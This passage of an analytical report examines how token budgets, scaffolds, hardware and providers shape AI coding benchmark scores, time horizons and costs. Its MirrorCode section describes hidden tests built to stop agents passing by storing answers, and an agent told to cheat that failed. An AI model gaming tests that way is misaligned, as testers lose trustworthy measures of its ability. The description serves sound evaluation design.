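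The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with that uncertainty included. Confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. The growth rate could be affected if METR's stronger programmers worked on the harder tasks, but this possibility is untested.

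METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

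The models did worse on work in the update that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A week-long horizon therefore applies only to well-specified tasks with checkable results, as do the token estimates below.

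### From human hours to tokens

UK AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of the institute's own narrow cybersecurity tasks. In both sets, longer tasks needed more tokens, and the relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens = A × H^β.

Here H is the human time in hours, A is the number of tokens a one-hour task needs, and β is the exponent. If β is 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If β is 1.4, it needs about 2.6 times as many.

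UK AISI reports a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. These examples don't match the exponent if it is β in the formula above. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so if a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a week of work would take only 12 million, even with an exponent of 1.0.

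The examples make more sense if the researchers fitted human time as a function of tokens. Human time would then grow as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so tokens would grow as human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4. With β at 1.4, if a one-minute task takes 20,000 tokens, an hour-long task would take about 6 million and a task of one working week about 1.1 billion.

This is probably what UK AISI meant, but the institute doesn't specify the direction of the fit, and it also describes tokens as growing in proportion to human time, which would put β near 1. Taking the reciprocal of the exponent is also only approximate. When data are as widely scattered as these, inverting a line fitted to predict time from tokens gives a steeper slope than fitting a line to predict tokens from time.

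The table shows how much the exponent matters, assuming that a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens.

| Human time | β = 0.7 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| 8 hours | 9 million | 16 million | 37 million |
| 40 hours (one week) | 26 million | 80 million | 350 million |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 70 million | 320 million | 2.4 billion |

The two more likely columns differ by a factor of about two for a one-day task and nearly eight for a month-long one. A tester who assumes that inference needs grow in proportion to task length could therefore set the limit for month-long tasks far too low.

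One long cybersecurity exercise fits the middle column better. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, the predicted budget for a 20-hour task is 40 million with an exponent of 1.0 and about 130 million with an exponent of 1.4.

These figures are closer to minimums than to sensible budgets. For each task, UK AISI used the successful run that took the fewest tokens, and successful runs usually take more. The fit also excludes tasks that no agent solved. If agents failed some of these because the token cap was too low, the true curve is steeper for longer tasks.

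Human time is also a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use on a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens that agents used. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This is consistent with the power law, because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, where differences between individual tasks hide the trend. The trend is easier to see when tasks range from minutes to days.

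The power law helps to explain why scores rise so smoothly as budgets grow. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues studied the success rates of individual tasks in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. Success across a whole benchmark rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, but successful runs on any one task need fairly similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success on that task climbs from low to high over a narrow range of budgets. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly from minutes to days on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in budget puts roughly the same number of new tasks within reach.

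The narrow range also explains why splitting a budget among many short runs fails on long tasks, where a short run has almost no chance of succeeding.

### Horizons that depend on the budget

If longer tasks need more tokens, a token cap also limits the measured horizon. UK AISI estimated horizons for its narrow cybersecurity tasks at several token budgets, using an 80% chance of success instead of METR's usual 50%. At the current frontier, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

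A budget 20 times as large made the horizon six or seven times as long, so the horizon grew roughly as the budget to the power of 0.6 or 0.65. That exponent is a little below UK AISI's range of 0.7 to 1.0, if that range describes how human time grows with tokens. The result only weakly supports the steeper column in the table, because a model can also fail long tasks for reasons that extra tokens won't fix.

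The token budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. UK AISI had estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones do.

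These results are from cybersecurity, so they don't justify applying the 60% to METR's software trend. The same effect may occur to some degree in software, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain more from larger budgets on Terminal-Bench. But METR checks whether its models had enough tokens, so its time horizons may already include much of the gain that a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens would hide.

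### MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode was designed for tasks that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR and released it in 2026. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many software benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 of inference per task, even when a person would need weeks.

Each task asks the agent to rewrite an existing command-line program from scratch. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not read. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download a library that provides the same functionality.

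An agent solves a task only if its new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, which prevents an agent from passing by storing the expected answers in a table. Epoch AI scores the finished code on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the code can't call it. When the developers explicitly told an agent to cheat, it didn't succeed with the current setup.

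This design gives an agent much better feedback than an ordinary GitHub issue does. The original program is a legitimate oracle, because a developer replacing an old system would have one too. Long runs are therefore more likely to improve results on MirrorCode than on work with vague requirements.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that by mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Every tested model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, but none solved any of the large tasks. Many failed attempts still passed 90% or more of the tests.

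The best-known success is Claude Opus 4.7's version of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks without AI. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, but the task technically remains unsolved because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for editing dates.

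A single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, and the AI worked for 19 days without human help. The run presumably failed, since no model had solved a large task. More tokens might not have helped, because a model can get stuck.

Another large target is Pkl, Apple's configuration language. Clark (2026, *Import AI 466*) gives its size as 61,000 lines. Early attempts at Pkl stopped at a billion tokens, which cost about $550, and the developers thought a model might succeed with more tokens.

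That price, 55 cents per million tokens, allows a rough check of the power law. If the gotree run paid about the same rate, its $251 bought around 460 million tokens. Two to 17 working weeks is 80 to 680 hours. Starting from 2 million tokens for an hour, an exponent of 1.0 gives between 160 million and 1.4 billion tokens, and an exponent of 1.4 gives between 900 million and 18 billion. The gotree run fits an exponent of 1.0 much better. However, MirrorCode tasks may need unusually few tokens for their length, because the agent doesn't have to work out what the program should do.

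The agent may also remember some of the code, because the target programs are open source and the models have probably seen them in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of it and failed on some with signs of it. It concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but it can't rule out some contribution. Even partial memory could reduce the tokens needed, because an agent that remembers some of a program's structure makes fewer false starts.

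Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs from its public leaderboard and kept 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each of the 30 tasks gets three runs, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per run. At the earlier price, 10 billion tokens would cost about $5,500. The original study allowed a billion tokens on small and medium programs and had no time limit, so a leaderboard score can't be compared with the 56%. A run like the 19-day one would now stop after a week, even with tokens left.

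MirrorCode hasn't solved METR's shortage of long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post criticising METR's error bars, quotes a reply from a METR researcher who says MirrorCode was less representative of the existing suite than hoped. Models also seemed to have solved part of it while it was still in development. The researcher adds that long tasks are hard to create and that money isn't the only obstacle.

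### Returns to larger budgets for people and agents

A long run is worthwhile only if the agent keeps making progress. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents were good at trying out ideas quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

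Models have become much better since 2024, so those crossover points are out of date, but agents and humans still seem to differ in how their returns change with effort. The agents in *When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) gained less and less as their runs grew longer, whereas human contestants in past competitions got increasing returns.

In a July 2026 note on metrics of model ability, METR also draws curves of score against spending, with the agent's curve flattening sooner than the human's. METR thinks this is accurate for most current tasks but could change. To compare the two curves, a tester has to convert the agent's tokens and the person's hours into a common unit, usually dollars.

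METR also introduced the expenditure horizon, a measure meant to show when an agent becomes more expensive than a person, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $1,000 of their work. If an agent achieves a 2% speedup with its first $1,000 but only 0.5% with the next, the second $1,000 would be better spent on a person.

METR's paper on the expenditure horizon predates Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and matches its predecessor's performance with 26% fewer steps. Both improvements should lengthen its expenditure horizon.

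A time horizon and an expenditure horizon can therefore give very different impressions of the same model. The first measures how long a task an agent can finish, and the second measures how much a company should spend on the agent before hiring someone. On a task with a definite end, such as rebuilding gotree, the agent only has to finish, but making a program faster has no definite end, so an agent with diminishing returns eventually stops being worth the money.

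### Is progress being bought with inference?

If horizons double every few months because companies spend more on each run, the trend overstates how quickly AI is becoming useful. The philosopher Toby Ord compares growth in task length with growth in cost. Suppose agents can complete tasks three times as long each year. If the cost of a run also triples, the agent still costs the same fraction of what a person would. If the cost grows more slowly, agents are getting cheaper relative to people, and if it grows faster, part of the progress comes from higher spending.

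Ord divided the cost of a run by the time a human would need for the task to get an hourly rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240 in total and a 45-minute task about $10, a difference of around 25 times for a task less than three times as long. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the rate at its full horizon of 1.5 hours was $350 an hour, more than a human would charge. Because o3 fails half of the tasks of that length, the cost per success is about twice as high.

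These costs rise far more steeply than UK AISI's power law, even with an exponent of 1.4, because Ord follows a single model to the limit of its ability, where extra tokens achieve little. UK AISI takes the cheapest success by any model, so the figure for a long task usually comes from a stronger model. A tester who wants to find the limit of one particular model faces costs more like Ord's.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that rising inference costs are often misinterpreted. He divides a model's cost curve into two parts. In the first, cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, as it does for people. In the second, returns level off and each further gain takes more compute than the last. Better models are somewhat more efficient, and their costs stay proportional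 to task length for longer tasks.

Suppose one model completes one-hour tasks for $3 and its successor completes ten-hour tasks for $30. Greenblatt wouldn't call this inference scaling, because the cost per hour of human work is the same. If the successor needed $300, that cost would be ten times higher, and some of the progress would have come from spending more. Gains from spending more per hour of work stop being useful once the agent costs as much as a person.

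Redwood Research later estimated that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as humans for tasks at the models' 50% horizon, and found that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. It argues that automation is currently limited by the models' ability rather than their cost.

The gotree run fits this estimate. At $100 an hour, an engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000 for 2 to 17 weeks of work, so the $251 run cost 0.4% to 3% as much. For a 40-hour task, the power law gives 80 to 350 million tokens. At 55 cents per million, those tokens would cost $44 to $193, or 1–5% of the engineer's $4,000. The 19-day run cost $2,600, which is also far less than the cost of the months of work it was meant to replace.

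In a February 2026 reply to Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling*, Ord accepted that the early part of the curve looks even better than Greenblatt had suggested. For some models, the horizon seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute or faster, so doubling compute would allow tasks more than 30 times as long. He added that this strengthens the case for treating the two parts of the curve separately.

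But Ord pointed out that newer models don't always beat older ones at the same price. Apart from o1-preview, which was worse throughout, the OpenAI models' curves crossed, so each was cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Costs were also mixed in MirrorCode, where GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

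Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different points on the curve. Ord's most alarming figures come from models near their limits in 2025, while Redwood's 3% describes tasks at the 50% horizon. Greenblatt's distinction seems right for tasks with a clear specification, where higher costs mostly reflect larger tasks. Ord's worry applies better to open-ended work, such as repeatedly speeding up a program, where additional spending brings smaller and smaller gains.

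*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that an older model given a much larger inference budget can only partly catch up with newer ones. About 25 times as much inference could make up for using a tenth of the training compute, but in every release period scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget, and their advantage per token was greatest on the harder and longer tasks. The largest budget worth using also grew over time, so a token limit that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

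## What must be reported before two coding scores can be compared?

In a June 2026 essay, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Their scores are close when each model runs at its maximum, but far apart when both use the same number of tokens.

Suppose an older model scores 60% with 2 million tokens per task and 80% with 10 million. Its successor scores 82% with 2 million and gains nothing from more. Their best scores differ by 2 points, which could be luck, while their scores at 2 million tokens differ by 22 points. Both comparisons are accurate, but a reader who sees only the first will conclude that almost nothing has changed.

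In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute instead. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made an early case for controlling cost and plotted agents' accuracy on HumanEval against their API bills.

### Turning a curve into one number

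People still want a single number for a table, and there are several ways to get one from a curve. METR's July 2026 note on metrics describes the main ones, and comparing two hypothetical agents shows how much the choice matters.

Agent A solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks with a budget of $1 per task, 50% with $10 and 52% with $100. Agent B solves 20%, 45% and 70% at the same budgets. Between these budgets, scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, and neither agent improves above $100.

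| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 per task | 50% | 45% | A |
| Score at $100 per task | 52% | 70% | B |
| Score at the plateau | 52% | 70% | B |
| Spending needed to score 40% | $1 | about $6 | A |
| Spending needed to score 60% | impossible | about $40 | B |
| Gain from $10 to $100 | 2 points | 25 points | B |
| Lowest cost per success | $2.50 | $5.00 | A |

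Most evaluations report the score at a fixed budget. METR thinks this is fine when curves flatten early, because any reasonable budget then gives much the same result. Here, A leads below about $16.50 and B leads above it, so the tester's choice of budget determines which one scores higher. A tester may still have a good reason to choose a low budget. METR quotes UK AISI's explanation that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its cyber tasks were too high to calculate time horizons.

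Comparing scores at the plateau avoids choosing an arbitrary budget, but it is possible only if the curve levels off. The plateau score also doesn't reflect price, so Agent B would get the same 70% even if it needed $100,000 per task.

The cost of reaching a fixed score is useful for tracking how quickly a given ability gets cheaper. However, that cost depends on the target score, and no cost can be given for Agent A at a target of 60%. METR suspects that new models often reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Tracking the cost of an old score would miss this progress.

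Returns to expenditure are the slope of the curve of score against spending. If scores rise with the logarithm of spending, the natural figure to report is the points gained per tenfold increase in spending. If scores follow a power law, the natural figure is the elasticity, which is the percentage rise in score for each 1% rise in spending. Neither figure measures how good the agent is. For example, an agent that goes from 1% to 26% has the same 25-point gain as Agent B.

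Cost per success combines price and reliability. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a single problem as

v = C / R,

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds. With independent attempts, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so a $1 attempt that works 40% of the time costs $2.50 per success. If R is zero, the cost is infinite.

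The table applies this formula to averages over a benchmark, which is common but can mislead. Agent A's 40% might come from an 80% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Retrying would then cost $1.25 per success on the first half and never succeed on the second. The formula also assumes that someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded, so it has the same weakness as pass@k.

Ranking agents by cost per success favours those that do easy work cheaply, even when the hard work is worth much more. Suppose a company pays an expert to do every task the agent fails. If the expert charges $200, the cheapest choice in the example is Agent A with a budget of $10, at $10 + 0.50 × $200 = $110 per task. Agent B with a budget of $100 would cost $160. If the expert charges $1,000, Agent A costs $510 and Agent B costs $400, so the company should buy the more expensive runs. METR's expenditure-adjusted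 score generalises this calculation by assigning a value to success and using the budget that suits each agent best.

Real rankings shift in similar ways. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks and found the Pareto frontier for each, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and cost. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark, so on the other eight a cheaper run was at least as accurate.

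The meaning of any of these measures can depend on whether the budget is a cap or an average and whether the agent knows it. "$10 per task" may be a cap on every run or an average that lets the agent spend $200 on a hard task and almost nothing on an easy one, and METR points out that these are different production processes. An agent that knows its budget may also work differently, as a person would with a day or a week to finish. Ramp's experiments suggest that current agents mostly don't adjust their work this way, but a report should say what the agent was told.

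### Tokens, dollars or hours

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, and price changes don't affect the count. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and developers divide text into tokens differently. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 is the smaller model, but its run would have been cheaper only if its average token cost less than 30% as much as Opus 5's.

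In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and token use in three of eight benchmarks. It was on the frontier for accuracy and dollar cost in only one, because the few tokens it used were expensive.

Testers also have to decide which models' tokens to count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* excluded the tokens used by the model that judged whether answers were the same. That is reasonable for a model that only compares answers, but a verifier that chooses between patches is part of the system being tested, so its tokens should be counted.

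Measuring inference budgets in dollars puts large and small models on one scale and can include other costs, such as renting processors for an agent's experiments. The main drawback is that prices change while the model stays the same. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Both prices will later double, which will also double the cost of every task in an evaluation that used the introductory rates.

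Price cuts can also look like gains in efficiency. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced prices for GPT-6.2 Astra 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's for input and output, and 60% lower for cached input. The new rates per million tokens are $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input, which implies old rates of $10, $50 and $1. The 100-turn run from the start of the report has 200,000 new input tokens, 9.9 million cached input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. Ignoring any charge for writing to the cache, it would cost $14.40 at the old rates and $7.56 at the new ones.

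OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor by 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on the command line, at less than a third of the cost. On runs like the one above, lower prices alone would cut the cost by a factor of 1.9. The remaining reduction, a factor of about 1.6 or more, would have to come from using fewer tokens. If a report gives token counts by type and the date of the price list, readers can separate the two effects and recalculate the cost later.

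Wall-clock time matters to a developer waiting for a fix or a company facing an attack, but it is the hardest unit to reproduce because it depends on the provider's servers. Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Fast mode could raise the score under a one-hour limit, since the agent gets more done before the deadline, but lower it under a $10 limit, since the same money buys half as many tokens.

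Elapsed time also doesn't measure how much work was done in parallel. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That could be as much as 30,000 hours of agent work.

The best unit for an inference budget depends on the purpose. Tokens suit comparisons of one model with itself at different budgets, dollars suit comparisons between models, and hours suit work with a deadline. Recording all three takes the tester almost no extra work, because the scaffold normally logs them.

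### Hardware, scaffolds and providers

Two runs with the same model, tasks and token budget can score differently because of the computer the agent works on. Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed any environment that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider allowed environments to exceed it briefly.

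Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested six resource settings with the same Claude model and scaffold. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs at the strict setting and 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. The success rate differed by no more than noise between these two settings, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

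Without any cap, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain. The rest came from strategies that work only on a machine with ample resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. The success rate was 6 points higher without a cap than at the strict setting.

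One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages and, if the memory limit is tight, run out of memory before writing any code for the task. Others implement the mathematics from scratch, which needs little memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which AI models appear more capable.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that testers specify both a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the system kills the environment. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until testers document and match their setups.

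Terminal-Bench 4.0, recalibrated using Anthropic's method, gives every task a flat limit of eight hours. Frontier models now rarely or never time out, which removes much of the distortion from slow servers, but scores from 4.0 are not comparable with earlier ones. Under the benchmark's new version numbering, a change in the first number means testers must rerun their agents, a change in the second means they can regrade old runs, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

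The choice of scaffold can affect scores more than hardware does. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. These differences are larger than the gains from best-of-n selection for any of the Claude models discussed earlier. Epoch AI therefore lists Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and agent software instead of for models alone.

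Deciding whether to test every model with the same scaffold is harder. A shared scaffold removes one difference between the tests, but it may suit one model better than another, perhaps because a developer trained its model on similar tools. Testing each model with its best scaffold comes closer to what customers get, but then part of the gap in scores comes from the scaffolds. Results from both setups would show how large that part is.

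An open model's score can also depend on the provider, because many companies serve the same weights. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 through 15 providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%. The causes included cut-off responses, token limits lower than advertised, and settings the provider failed to pass on to the model. Newer models tended to fare worse, so scores from the week of a release are especially likely to reflect a provider's mistakes.

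Missing tasks are easier to correct for. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on those 477 could be from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would have solved. A reader can work out this range only if the developer reports how many tasks it ran, as OpenAI did.

### What developers disclose

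Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) gives the effort level, sampling settings and number of trials. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic took competitors' scores from their own publications instead of rerunning their models. This is normal practice, since rerunning every rival model is expensive, but it means one table can mix scores from several setups.

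R&D World (2026) shows the problem in a table of Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores compiled from such documents. Fable 5 scores 84.3%, and GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own scaffold. Because the scaffolds differ, the 0.9-point gap does not show which model is better.

Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, but they are the same model with different safeguards. In 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, a safeguard stopped the model partway through and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The 84.3% is a fair measure of the product that customers use, while the 88.0% is more relevant for assessing the risk from the underlying model.

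Even careful documentation contains errors. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high. A reader of the original version would have believed that more reasoning always helped on this benchmark.

More recent launches also report effort levels. For example, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 at xhigh effort. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, according to the AI software company Vellum. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, more than double Fable 5's 24.7%, so luck can't explain the improvement. Checking a score against an outside result is more useful than reporting another decimal place. Anthropic's score for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, 29.0%, was close to the 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which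 uses three trials per task.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 gives relative costs for many of its scores. For example, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, with both at maximum effort. Including the cost ratio is much more informative than giving the scores alone, but readers can't tell from it what either run cost or how the scores would change at another budget.

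The announcement's comparison with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, is less even. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra ran at its xhigh setting on all 122 tasks and Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. Fable's score covered only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, its score on all 122 could be from 46% to 54%. The cost comparison also sets Fable at its most expensive setting against Astra at a cheaper one. At a lower effort setting, Fable might have scored almost as high for much less money.

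Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises its length but complains that it often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean, and that it switches between two older Gemini models as the point of comparison, so that Argon always comes out ahead. These criticisms concern safety results, not coding scores, but they show that a long report can still lack the details a reader needs.

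### Whose budget should a test use?

Disclosure lets readers compare scores, but the tester still has to choose a budget. There are three main positions on which budget to use, each suited to a different question.

In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Noam Brown raises a concern about what a well-resourced actor could do. He says that safety evaluations typically spend less than $100, while a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on inference, which is over 100,000 times as much. If a safety threshold were a score of 60%, a test with $10 per task would find both invented agents below it, even though Agent B crosses it at about $40.

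Brown also sees large budgets as a preview of ordinary use, because an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving complex maths problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Halving every three months would bring $1 million down to about $62,500 in a year. Prices for a newly discovered ability may fall faster than that, but it will probably take more than a year for the ability to reach ordinary use.

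A budget of $10 million is less useful on a benchmark of small bugs than in a real attack, because a state would spend that much on one important project, not on each of 500 GitHub issues. Extra money also does little when an agent keeps repeating itself, as on SWE-Bench Pro. Very large budgets therefore make the most sense for long, open-ended tasks on which scores are still rising.

The second position is to test with what ordinary users spend. This shows a company what it will get if it buys the model and uses it normally, with one run at a default setting. It also matters for safety. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end of the curve shows which abilities people with few resources can use. Far more people could use a harmful ability that costs $2 than one that costs $2 million.

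Comparing models at equal budgets answers the third question, whether models are improving and how fast. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations under one protocol and over the same wide range of compute. The range matters because a single shared budget can favour either side. A small budget hides the gains that newer models make in long runs, while a very large one can hide savings like those in the GPT-5.5 example. Equal budgets also need a unit, since two models that use the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts.

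These positions conflict only if a tester has to publish one number. A curve from $1 to $1,000 per task would cover an ordinary user's budget and show the trend, but it would reach only part of the way to a state's budget. To cover the rest, testers would have to spend much more or extrapolate.

The choice matters in practice because AI developers have safety frameworks, which specify the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. Brown wants developers to update these frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use, and wants safety evaluations to project what a model could do with more inference than the test allowed. McFadyen and colleagues don't mention the frameworks by name, but they ask evaluators to match protocols and compute ranges when using scores for safety thresholds, and to justify their protocol based on the actor they have in mind.

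A threshold such as "The model can carry out a complex cyberattack" doesn't specify a budget, so a developer could make the same model pass or fail by changing the token cap. A usable threshold would specify the actor, the spending per attempt, the number of attempts, the scaffold and any feedback the agent receives.

### What a report should contain

For a coding score, the following items would let a reader judge most comparisons:

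- The exact model version, effort level and sampling settings, and the share of runs in which a safeguard or fallback model intervened.
- The benchmark version, the number of tasks, and how the score treats excluded tasks.
- The scaffold and its version, including tools, compaction and what the agent knew about its budget.
- Every limit on tokens, turns, time and money, with the types of token each limit covers, the share of runs that hit it and how the tester scored those runs.
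- The number of runs per task, the measure (pass@1, pass@k or best-of-n with its selection rule), the submissions allowed per run and any feedback on them.
- The average tokens of each type, dollars and hours per run, with the date of the price list.
- The guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, and the API provider.
- Scores at several budgets, with standard errors.
- Which competitors' scores the tester measured and which it copied from elsewhere.

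## Can outside testers afford what developers spend?

Measuring a score at several budgets, with enough runs to estimate a standard error, costs several times as much as measuring it once. Suppose a tester runs an agent six times, as METR does, on each of 100 tasks. The table shows what those 600 runs cost at three prices per run.

| Price per run | Example | One model at one setting | Four models at three settings each |
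|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | A typical benchmark budget for one task | $3,000 | $36,000 |
| $250 | Rebuilding gotree in MirrorCode | $150,000 | $1.8 million |
| $2,600 | The 19-day MirrorCode run | $1.56 million | $18.7 million |

Most suites mix short and long tasks, and the longest few can account for most of the cost. If 80 of 100 tasks cost $5 per run, 15 cost $250 and five cost $2,600, running the suite six times costs $102,900, of which $78,000 goes on the five longest tasks. Those five are also the most informative about a strong model, which will probably solve nearly all the short ones.

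A developer can run these tests on computers it already controls, but an outside tester has to pay the list price or ask the developer for free credits.

### What developers spend on their own agents

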